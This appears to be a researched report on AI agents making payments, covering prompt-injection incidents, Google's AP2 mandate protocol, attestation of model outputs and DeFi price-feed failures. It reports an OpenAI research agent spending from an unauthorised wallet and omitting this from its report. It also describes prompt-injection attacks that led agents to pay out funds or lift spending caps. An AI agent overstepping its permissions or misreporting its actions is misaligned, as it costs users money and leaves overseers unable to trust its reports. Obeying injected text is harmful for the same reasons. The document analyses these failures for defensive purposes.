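The models in these tests produced answers for other software to act on. An AI agent is a program in which a model also chooses actions, such as sending an email or calling a function that transfers money. If nothing checks calls to that function, the money moves as soon as the model makes one.

### The Freysa contest

A game called Freysa tested this arrangement in public in November 2024. A language model controlled a cryptocurrency fund and was told that it must never release the money and that this rule could not change. Anyone could pay to send the model a message, and whoever persuaded it to pay out would win the whole fund.

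The prize fund in the Freysa game started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500. Bitcoinist reported that 70% of the fees went into the prize and the developers kept the rest. By the time the model paid out, 195 players had made 482 attempts and the prize had reached $47,316.05, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The winner misled the model about what its transfer function was for.

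The model refused 481 of the 482 attempts (99.8%), but the one that succeeded took the entire fund. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 482 fail is less than 1%. For a 95% chance that they all fail, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than about one in 9,400.

Error rates measured on ordinary documents, such as dividend notices, are therefore a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model misreads it. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the last message cost $449.22. At that price, an attempt was worth buying for anyone with a better than one in 105 chance of winning.

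Freysa was a game that its developers meant people to attack, and its model is now at least two years old, but a better model would reduce, not remove, the weakness in its design. The rule against paying was text for the model to read, and the transfer function worked even if the model broke the rule. Code that rejected every transfer would have withstood any message, but it would also have made the game impossible to win.

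### Agents with wallets in 2026

In May 2026, an attacker used a message on the social network X to make xAI's chatbot Grok and the crypto trading agent Bankrbot transfer three billion DRB tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. The transfer was valid on the blockchain, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the attacker did not need the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers.

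AMBCrypto put the loss at about $170,000 and cited reports that the attacker returned 80% to 88% of it under public pressure, though official statements had not fully confirmed this. If the reports are right, the net loss was between $20,000 and $34,000. The recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation, since it appears nobody could reverse the transfer.

An agent can also spend money without permission when nobody is attacking it. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that the model failed to get free tokens and then used a funded wallet it had no authorisation to spend from. The tokens had little real value, but the agent also left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI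 Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. A supervisor who read only that report would have missed the payment, so a firm has to check an agent's spending against bank or blockchain records.

### Instructions and data in the same text

A conventional payment program keeps its instructions in code and its data in separate fields. If the payee field contains the words "double the amount", the program treats them as a name. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the agent has fetched as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the rules priority, which makes the model likely to follow them but does not guarantee that it will.

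Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may write to the model directly, as Freysa's players did, or plant the text in something the agent will read, where the user may never see it. *Agentic AI Security Risks in Web3*, a guide by the security firm Sherlock, lists social posts, documents, web pages and emails as places where such text can appear.

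A model that only extracts fields from a dividend notice has no tool for sending money, so text planted in the notice can only change the extracted record. That can still cause a wrong payment if a payment system acts on the record without review. Agreement among several models offers limited protection, because they all read the same notice and may all be influenced by the planted text.

Better models have not removed the problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found they could get nine of ten frontier models to lift spending caps set by users, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

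### What the user signs

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker, which means that protection has to come from software outside the model.

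AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, which has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the payee, the amount and the card or account. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs both mandates.

A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates that contain conditions instead of a final basket. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, which the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase. The open mandates name this key, so another agent cannot use them.

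The user has to approve the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. This stops a manipulated agent from displaying one set of conditions and obtaining a signature on another. But the agent drafts the conditions, so if it turns a $100 limit into $1,000, the screen will accurately show $1,000 and the user has to notice the error.

The signature may not come from the user's own key. AP2 lets merchants and payment firms rely on a list of trusted agent providers, and the key in its sample open mandate is labelled as a provider's. One company may also run both the agent and the trusted surface. If the user later complains, the evidence that they agreed would then come from a company with an interest in the outcome.

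### What merchants and payment firms can check

Before a purchase goes through, AP2 requires the following checks.

| Who checks | What they verify |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandate is valid, refers to the basket the merchant signed, and meets the user's conditions |
| Credential provider (which supplies the card or account details) and, where applicable, the card network | The payment mandate is valid and within the user's limits |
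| Merchant's payment processor | The payment details it receives are valid for this particular purchase |

Ordinary code must carry out these checks, even at a firm that uses a language model to communicate with agents. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user restrict the payee, the amount of each payment, the total budget, and the frequency and dates of payments. In the sample transaction, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one named shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds after the mandate is created. A manipulated agent could not have used that mandate to pay $2,000 or to pay a different shop.

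The limits are weaker against repeated use. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, but the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker that may ignore this rule. The security guidance allows payment firms to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. If a mandate allows $200 per purchase and sets no total budget, an agent that signed two purchases could spend $400 unless a payment firm stopped the second.

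Moving a spending limit into code does not by itself make the limit right, because software can misread it. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, and its sample transaction accordingly writes $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A payment firm whose programmers followed that example would read 20000 as $20,000 and enforce a limit a hundred times too high. Testing should catch this mistake, which is the same kind of scale error that models make when they read financial documents.

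The bank that issued the card may know much less about a purchase than the merchant does. According to PayPal, the payment mandate in AP2's first version could accompany the card authorisation to show the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. To protect privacy, AP2 keeps the basket details in the checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant. A code links the two mandates so that someone can put them together in a dispute.

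### What a valid mandate leaves open

A valid mandate is evidence that somebody with the right key approved a purchase within certain limits, but not that the purchase was sensible. In the sample transaction, every check would pass even if another shop sold the same item for $120, or if planted text had led the agent to choose an inferior product. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2, distinguishes a correctly executed payment from a sound decision and notes that a mandate signed after manipulation is still cryptographically valid.

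AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly, and they aim to limit the resulting loss. This is a reasonable goal for shopping, because a user who sets a $200 limit knows roughly how much is at stake. But code can enforce only conditions that have a defined test, such as a price ceiling. For a condition like "close to the main stage", somebody must define which seats count, or the agent decides. A merchant who is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm.

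Setting a payment limit in advance works poorly for dividends. A shopper knows their maximum price before the agent starts, but the correct dividend comes from the notice that the model is reading. A limit wide enough for every genuine dividend would let many wrong ones through, and a limit set from the extracted record would repeat any errors in that record.

AP2 also does not establish who the agent is. According to Eco, a company that writes about crypto payments, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding a signature to the requests it sends to a merchant's website. A merchant could use both protocols, but a properly identified agent can still make a bad purchase.

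### Adoption and liability in late 2026

AP2 was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. Lumar's *AP2*, a page from a company that assesses websites, rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" on 28 July and noted that nobody had independently measured it. In April, Google had given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and the alliance's working groups are still developing it. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent proves that consent to banks, networks and merchants.

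Mastercard, meanwhile, added risk services to its Agent Pay programme in September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November, as PYMNTS reported in *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The two card networks are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). These launches show that agents can get payment credentials, but not how many purchases they make without a person present.

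Common rules for card payments were still in draft. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for cards, asked for comments on a framework for agent payments. The framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

There was still no agreement on who should bear the loss. AP2 supplies evidence that card networks can use when they set liability rules, but leaves others to handle disputes. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reported that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's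 purchase.

The attorney's proposal would cover an agent that spent $300 despite a $200 limit, if the payment system allowed the payment. It would not clearly cover an agent that made a poor $199 purchase because planted text misled it, since that agent stayed within its limits. A mandate could then weaken the shopper's position, because the merchant can produce a signed record that the purchase met the shopper's conditions.

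## What attestation of a model's output proves

A signed mandate is evidence of what a shopper approved. A record that a model has extracted from a document can come with similar evidence, called an attestation. An attestation is a statement, signed by a party or machine, that a specific fact about some data is true.

Suppose a company announces a dividend of €0.45 a share, but a model extracts €4.50 from the notice. The firm that runs the model could attach evidence about the notice, the model and the people who approved the record. All of that evidence could be valid even though the amount is ten times too high.

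### Evidence about the notice

The simplest evidence is a hash of the notice, a short code computed from the file. Chainlink's 2025 software computed one before the models read the notice. Anyone who has the PDF later can compute its hash again and compare the two to see whether the file has changed. This check is reliable as long as nobody can construct a different file with the same hash, which is believed to be infeasible for the standard hash functions. A matching hash doesn't show that the notice is genuine or that the issuer hasn't since corrected it.

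An issuer can show that a notice is genuine by adding an electronic seal, an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. EU law recognises a "qualified" seal, which must meet stricter requirements than an ordinary one. Courts must presume that data with a qualified seal is intact and comes from the stated origin, according to Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, and the UK has kept the same rule. Courts do not have to presume that the contents are true. This matters little for a dividend notice, since the issuer decides the dividend, but somebody still has to read the notice.

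If the issuer has published the notice only on its website, a firm can use a web proof to show others where the notice came from. An ordinary secure connection to a website (TLS) does not provide this evidence. The website and the user share the same secret keys, so the user could alter the website's reply and compute a matching checksum, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) described the first system to solve this problem without special hardware or changes to the website.

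TLSNotary, an open-source project, adds a verifier to the connection between a user and a website. The user and the verifier each hold part of the keys, so the user cannot forge a reply alone. A notary can act as the verifier on behalf of others and sign a statement that it took part in a genuine session with the website. Anyone who relies on this statement must trust that the notary did not collude with the user, although they can require signatures from several notaries.

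In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), proving a 2 KB reply took between 3.6 and 15.5 seconds, depending on the connection and the software. A faster mode, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic, took one to two seconds but is secure only if nobody interferes with the network between the verifier and the website. A dividend notice is usually longer than 2 KB, but it is public, so the user can show the verifier the whole reply. The reply's length then has almost no effect on the proving time, according to TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026). The software reached its first beta release in November 2026.

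A web proof establishes more when the page needs no interpretation. If a bank's website lists a transfer of €500, the amount is already in a field, and the bank is the authority on it. A dividend notice is just as authoritative, but a model can pick the wrong amount or date from it. If the page belongs to a data vendor, the proof shows what the vendor published, which may contain mistakes.

### Evidence about the model

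A web proof can also cover a call to a commercial model. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (*VET Your Agent*, 2025) built a trading agent that proves what a model provider's server returned, with an overhead typically below three times a direct call. With this proof, a data vendor could not change the model's answer from €0.45 to €4.50 and claim that the model produced it. But the proof does not show which model the provider ran. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified.

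The vendor could also repeat the call and keep the answer it prefers. Suppose that a model returns a particular wrong date in 1% of runs. The chance of getting that date at least once in 300 runs is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the web proof for that run would be valid. Grigor and colleagues list this kind of selective disclosure among the things a dishonest operator may do, and they do not claim to have ruled it out. A rule that allows only one run per document would help if somebody outside the firm could enforce it.

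Hardware attestation can give evidence of which software ran. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that is meant to prevent the operator from reading or changing its memory. When software starts there, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A custodian can compare the measurement with the one it expects. If the software also checks the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the attestation is evidence that the stated model ran. If the software only sends the notice to a model elsewhere, the attestation does not cover that model.

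Language models can now run in enclaves with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of only about 1–3% on the newer B200 in a well-configured system, though standard software could lose 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

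Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, replaced its web proofs with an enclave at Amazon Web Services in 2026. This cut the time to verify a payment from about 30 seconds to under one second, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). TLSNotary promotes web proofs, but it accepts that the change made payment attestations harder to forge. It also notes that a matching measurement shows only that the expected program loaded. Someone still has to read the source code, which Peer had not yet published, and confirm that it produces that measurement.

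The protection also depends on who has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that an attacker with such access could extract the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protections. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the individual machines, which would mean trusting that organisation as well as the manufacturer.

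A cryptographic proof of inference does not depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then runs the model, expresses the calculation as a large set of equations, and produces a proof that the output satisfies them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

A proof takes seconds to check but much longer to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one inference by Llama-2-7B, an older model, takes 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify. A model normally needs one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly 18 days, at about 13 minutes a pass.

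Newer systems save time by proving a whole output at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one system, DeepProve, that proves between 86 and 174 tokens a minute. At that rate, a dividend record of 300 tokens would take about two to three and a half minutes, which is acceptable when the payment is days away. But DeepProve reached those speeds on models with 124 million and 270 million parameters, and the best model in the annual-report test described earlier was 100 times larger than the larger of these.

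Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would make proofs practical for dividend records. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the vendor published neither the proving time nor the memory use, so the figure may not measure the speed of proving. Methods that need less computation check only part of the calculation and give weaker guarantees than a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which describes one such method, verification takes about 12 milliseconds.

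Even a full proof ties the output only to the weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider could choose weights that make a large model do little more work than a small one, and its proofs would still pass. A custodian can avoid this by requiring an open model and checking that the commitment matches the published weights. This is impossible with the GPT, Gemini and Claude models in Chainlink's pilots because their weights are secret, and only the companies that hold those weights could produce the proofs.

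### Signatures from oracle nodes

A smart contract can also rely on signatures from a group of oracle nodes. Each node processes the notice and signs the record it produces, and the contract accepts a record if enough nodes have signed it. If seven of ten nodes must sign, seven dishonest nodes could forge a record, and four could block one by refusing to sign.

Having multiple nodes query the models is the most established of the methods on blockchains. Chainlink reports that it has delivered more than 18 billion data points across all its services, not only records from language models. The cost grows with the number of nodes, since ten nodes that each query three models make 30 model calls for every notice. The extra nodes still do not catch mistakes that the models share.

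### What each scheme certifies

The table applies four questions to the dividend record. "No" means that the scheme provides no evidence on the question.

| Scheme | Is the source authentic? | Is the document unaltered? | Did the stated model run? | Is the extracted value right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the notice | No | Yes, since somebody computed the hash | No | No |
| Issuer's seal on the notice | Yes | Yes, since the issuer sealed it | No | No |
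| Web proof of the notice | Yes, if the notary is honest | Yes, since the website sent it | No | No |
| Web proof of a model call | No | No | Only on the provider's word | No |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | Yes, if the enclave is secure and the attestation covers the model | No |
| Proof of inference | No | No | Yes, with the committed weights | No |
| Node signatures | On the nodes' word | On the nodes' word | On the nodes' word | Only that the nodes agreed |
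| Institution's signature | On the institution's word | On the institution's word | No | Only if the signer checked it |

Combining the schemes does not fill the last column. Let *x* be the notice and *M* the model. A hash, a web proof and a proof of inference can together establish that *x* is the issuer's notice and that the record *y* is what the model produced from it:

*y* = *M*(*x*)

The payment is right only if *y* is also the dividend the issuer declared, which depends on what the notice means. If the model misreads one notice in 100, it will still do so when every record has a valid proof.

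A person or a second model can check the value by comparing it with what the notice means, although the second model may make the same mistake as the first.

The other way is to compare it with an independent source, such as the figure that an issuer or its agent enters directly through DTCC's AnnounceDirect. Two vendors' files are independent only if the vendors read the notice separately. If both bought the record from the same supplier, their agreement adds no evidence that the record is correct.

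An issuer could also publish the amount and dates as structured data and seal that data. The seal would be evidence that the issuer itself stated €0.45. The issuer could still mistype the amount, and someone would have to decide which version prevails if the data and the notice differ. But this approach uses the cheapest technology in the table and removes the step where the model's error occurs.

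### The case for attestation

The schemes are still useful because they address dishonesty, which accuracy tests do not measure. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own AI agents for financial gain. Xia and colleagues note that a provider could secretly substitute a smaller or cheaper model for the one it advertises. An error rate measured on the advertised model would then be misleading.

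Attestation also makes errors easier to trace. In the 2025 pilot, Chainlink's software gave each document an identifier that stayed with it throughout the process. Suppose a vendor discovers in March that one version of its model has been misplacing decimal points since January. If every record includes the hash of its notice and the model version, the vendor can quickly list the records to recheck. Otherwise, staff may have to reread every notice from those three months. Speed matters because corrections can have a deadline, such as DTC's 90-day limit.

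Signed records also help establish who is responsible for an error. If a vendor's signed file contains €0.45 and the custodian's payment message contains €4.50, the error arose at the custodian. An ordinary log would be enough if both firms trusted whoever kept it, but they may not in a dispute over €810 million.

### Signing a record that a model has filled in

A signature from a depository or another attestor can fill the gap in the table only if the signer compared the amount with the notice. The signature doesn't prove that they did, because it is the same whether they spent ten minutes on the comparison or two seconds clicking a button.

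In 2010, Ally Financial admitted that employees had signed affidavits for US foreclosures without reviewing them, a practice known as robo-signing. HousingWire reported that JPMorgan Chase admitted the same problem. An affidavit is a sworn statement, so the signers were vouching for facts they had not checked. Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011 described weak controls at mortgage servicers and a preference for speed over quality. Internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

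An attestor of dividend records would face similar pressure. At the rate of 1.4 million events a year assumed earlier for DTCC, about 5,600 records would need signing every working day. That would take 58 people working eight-hour days at five minutes a record, or two people at ten seconds a record. The signatures would look the same either way, and if the model were right 99% of the time, a manager might not notice the difference for a while.

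The signer's knowledge also matters. A paying agent that received the amount directly from the issuer is an independent source, and would probably notice €4.50 even on a form someone else filled in. A depository employee who has only the PDF adds a second reading only if they read it themselves.

The signed statement should specify what the signer did. For a custodian, a statement that the amount, currency and record date match the notice with a particular hash is much more useful than "I approve this record", which leaves unclear what the signer checked. The specific statement also makes it harder for the signer to argue later that somebody else was responsible for the comparison.

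### What liability follows from signing

A signature helps identify the institution that approved a record, but it does not by itself make that institution pay for an error. In the EU, a record with a depository's qualified seal would be presumed to come from the depository. A custodian would not have to prove the record's origin, and the depository would have to rebut the presumption. Other seals are admissible as evidence but do not create this presumption. Chainlink describes its attestors' approvals as digital signatures, not as qualified seals.

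The European Commission says a seal can serve as evidence that an organisation issued a document. But the organisation's server can apply the seal automatically, so a seal on a dividend record would not show that an employee had looked at the record.

Whether the depository owes compensation for a wrong amount depends on its contracts and on the law of negligence and misstatement. Unless the contract excludes liability, a court could distinguish between a general approval and a specific statement that the amount was compared with the notice.

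DTC already relies on its participants' diligence and accepts no responsibility for losses when they fail to follow its procedures precisely. If similar terms applied to signed records, a custodian that paid €4.50 a share without reading the notice might have to bear the loss, even though the depository had signed the record.

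## Blockchain price feeds that were manipulated or misconfigured

Lending protocols on blockchains already act on signed numbers that nobody reviews. Such a protocol is a set of smart contracts that lends cryptocurrency from a common pool. Its oracle, called a price feed, supplies each token's price, and the contracts use each new price as soon as it arrives. If a price is wrong, borrowers can lose their collateral, or lenders their deposits, within minutes. These cases show what happens after a wrong number reaches a contract, although none of them involves a model that misread a document.

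### How a price feed controls a loan

A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. The protocol limits the debt to a certain share of the collateral's value. Suppose that the limit is 80%, and that somebody deposits 10 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) at a price of $2,000 and borrows $15,000. Many protocols express the safety of a loan as a health factor:

health factor = (collateral × price × limit) / debt

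The health factor here is (10 × 2,000 × 0.8) / 15,000, or about 1.07. If the price drops below $1,875, the health factor drops below 1 and anyone may liquidate the loan. A liquidator repays some of the debt and receives collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Liquidators use automated programs, so liquidation usually happens very quickly. It is meant to protect the lenders, who need the loan repaid while the collateral is still worth more than the debt.

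All of this depends on the reported price. If the feed overstates the value of the collateral, a borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. The lenders or the protocol's reserves absorb the unpaid remainder, which is called bad debt. If the feed understates the collateral's value, sound loans look unsafe and liquidators take the borrowers' collateral. Overstating the price of the borrowed token has the same effect, because it makes debts appear larger.

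In November 2020, Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, briefly traded at about $1.30 on Coinbase's exchange, which the lending protocol Compound relied on for its price feed. At that price, a borrower who owed 70,000 Dai against $100,000 of collateral would have owed $91,000, well over an 80% limit. Liquidations came to roughly $90 million. The feed had reported a price that people actually paid, but that price was a poor measure of what the debts were worth.

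### Mango Markets and the argument that the code allowed it

A price can also be wrong because someone manipulated it. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency out of Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts, and later returned about $67 million. US prosecutors alleged that he had artificially raised the price of certain perpetual futures (contracts that track a token's price and have no end date) and then borrowed against them with no intention of repaying. The US Department of Justice's *Man Charged in $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme* lists the charges as commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

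In April 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg on all three counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme* called the case the first in the US about manipulating cryptocurrency through open-market trades.

The defence argued that the platform had permitted every step. Eisenberg's lawyers described a "successful, legal trading strategy", according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Mango's software valued the collateral, offered a loan against it and paid the loan out. On this view, a person who uses a program as written has not deceived anyone.

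The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, partly agreed. On 23 May 2025, he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. On the wire fraud charge, Subramanian reasoned that Eisenberg had not misrepresented the collateral's value to Mango because the platform measured that value itself, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" carried a promise to repay.

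Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing in a brief of 22 December 2025 that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their loans above a minimum safety level. They also argued that Mango's algorithm was no different from the programs banks use to approve loans, and that deceiving a bank through its software is still fraud. The government could also retry the two vacated charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case* noted that civil suits by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, were still pending at the time of the ruling.

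The prosecutors' comparison with a bank is strong on one point, because a bank does not lose the protection of fraud law when it replaces a loan officer with a program. But a bank's customer signs an agreement and makes statements in an application, and Mango's user did neither. The defence has limits even under the 2025 ruling. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court judged trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market and did not treat Mango's rules as relevant to it.

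The lesson for anyone who builds automatic settlement is to write down what users owe one another when the data is wrong. If the code is the only statement of the rules, a court may have little else to hold a user to.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

The lending protocol Moonwell had a wrong price in February 2026 without any manipulation. One of the tokens it accepts, cbETH, represents ether that Coinbase has staked, which means locked up to help run Ethereum in return for a yield. Because the yield accumulates, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, the software has to multiply this ratio by the price of ether, which was then about $1,960:

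1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200

A new configuration failed to multiply the cbETH/ETH ratio by the dollar price of ETH, so Moonwell's contracts valued each cbETH at $1.12. The ratio was correct, but the contracts used it as a dollar amount. Language models also make this kind of unit error.

A liquidator could now repay about a dollar of debt and receive one cbETH, worth $2,200. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, and the borrowers still owed nearly everything they had borrowed. A smaller group put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. This left Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt.

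Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the risk firm Anthias Labs noticed the discrepancy four minutes after the change took effect and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new loans but not the liquidation of existing ones. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could skip them. Token holders had already had a chance to object to the faulty configuration, which came in through governance proposal MIP-X43, and the delay meant to help them catch bad changes now held up the correction.

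Moonwell's recovery proposal listed 181 borrowers with net losses of about $2.68 million, according to a summary on MEXC. It offered them about $310,000 at once, or 12% of the total, and the rest over 12 months from the protocol's future revenue. The plan still needed token holders' approval when The Cryptonomist (2026) reported on it on 19 February.

The borrowers' losses and the bad debt partly overlap, so adding them would overstate the damage. A borrower who loses $2,200 of collateral but never repays a $1,700 loan is only $500 worse off, and the protocol loses the other $1,700.

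### Whether AI was to blame

The code change lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author with a Moonwell developer. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the loss to this code. However, the co-author label does not show who wrote the faulty line or whether the developer told the model what unit the feed used.

The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said even senior developers could have made this mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the software company Trading Strategy, who said that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that Moonwell's tests did not check whether the price was sensible. The missing check seems to better explain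 how the error reached the live system. A test that compared the new price with the old one would have shown a fall of more than 99.9%.

Moonwell had also lost money through its price feeds twice in the previous autumn, which is another reason not to put much weight on the model. A gap between feed prices and market prices during a crash on 10 October 2025 cost it about $1.7 million. In November, a feed reported that a single wrsETH token was worth about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Somebody began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, and Moonwell ended up with almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The three incidents add up to about $7.2 million of bad debt in just over four months.

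### Aave's safety limit

Less than a month after Moonwell's error, a safeguard against wrong prices produced one at Aave, a much larger lending protocol. Aave accepts wstETH, another token for staked ether. Its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises by about 0.06–0.08% a week. Anyone who could push that rate up artificially could borrow too much, so Aave's contracts cap it:

cap = reference rate × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the reference date)

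If the feed reports a rate above the cap, the contracts use the cap instead.

By March 2026, nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year, and it stood at about 1.1572. Chaos Labs, in *Post-Mortem*, describes what happened when its software tried to bring it up to date. Chaos Labs is the firm that managed these settings for Aave. Its software correctly calculated that the rate had been about 1.2282 seven days earlier, and submitted that rate with that date. But the contract allowed the reference rate to rise by no more than 3% every three days:

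1.1572 × 1.03 ≈ 1.1919

No such limit applied to the date, so the contract recorded 1.1919 as the rate from a week before, although at normal growth the true rate had passed that level about ten months earlier. One week's permitted growth raised the cap to only 1.1939, while the real rate was about 1.229, so Aave's contracts undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

Each value was within its permitted range, but the combination was wrong. An extracted dividend record can have the same error if it pairs this year's payment date with last year's amount.

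The undervaluation pushed 34 accounts below the safety threshold, and liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH. The borrowers lost about 512 ether, or roughly $1 million, according to TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that the accounts "lost a combined $26 million", but that figure is the value of the collateral that changed hands, most of which went towards paying off the borrowers' own debts. Moonwell's borrowers lost far more relative to their collateral because their price was wrong by a factor of nearly 2,000.

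Aave could also correct its price sooner. According to its reply to *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes and alerted the others. Chaos Labs then cut the borrowing limit for wstETH to one token and corrected the reference rate by hand through the Risk Steward, a role that can change such settings without a full vote.

TokenLogic, which provides financial services to Aave, proposed refunding the borrowers in full from the treasury. Aave had already recovered about 155 ether in refunds and fees, and negotiations with one of the traders who had profited brought back another 42. This left a net cost of about 317 ether.

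The two risk firms disagreed about the cause. Chaos Labs blamed a configuration problem under the contract's constraints and saw no flaw in the design of the cap or of its own software. LlamaRisk replied that the 3% limit was a known and fixed property of the contract, so software that ignored it had produced an invalid update. LlamaRisk has the better argument, because Chaos Labs' software could have calculated in advance what the contract would do with the two values. LlamaRisk had an interest in the matter, since it wanted a role in approving such updates, but it described specifically how the missing test would work. The update would be run on a copy of the blockchain to see whether the cap ended up below the current rate.

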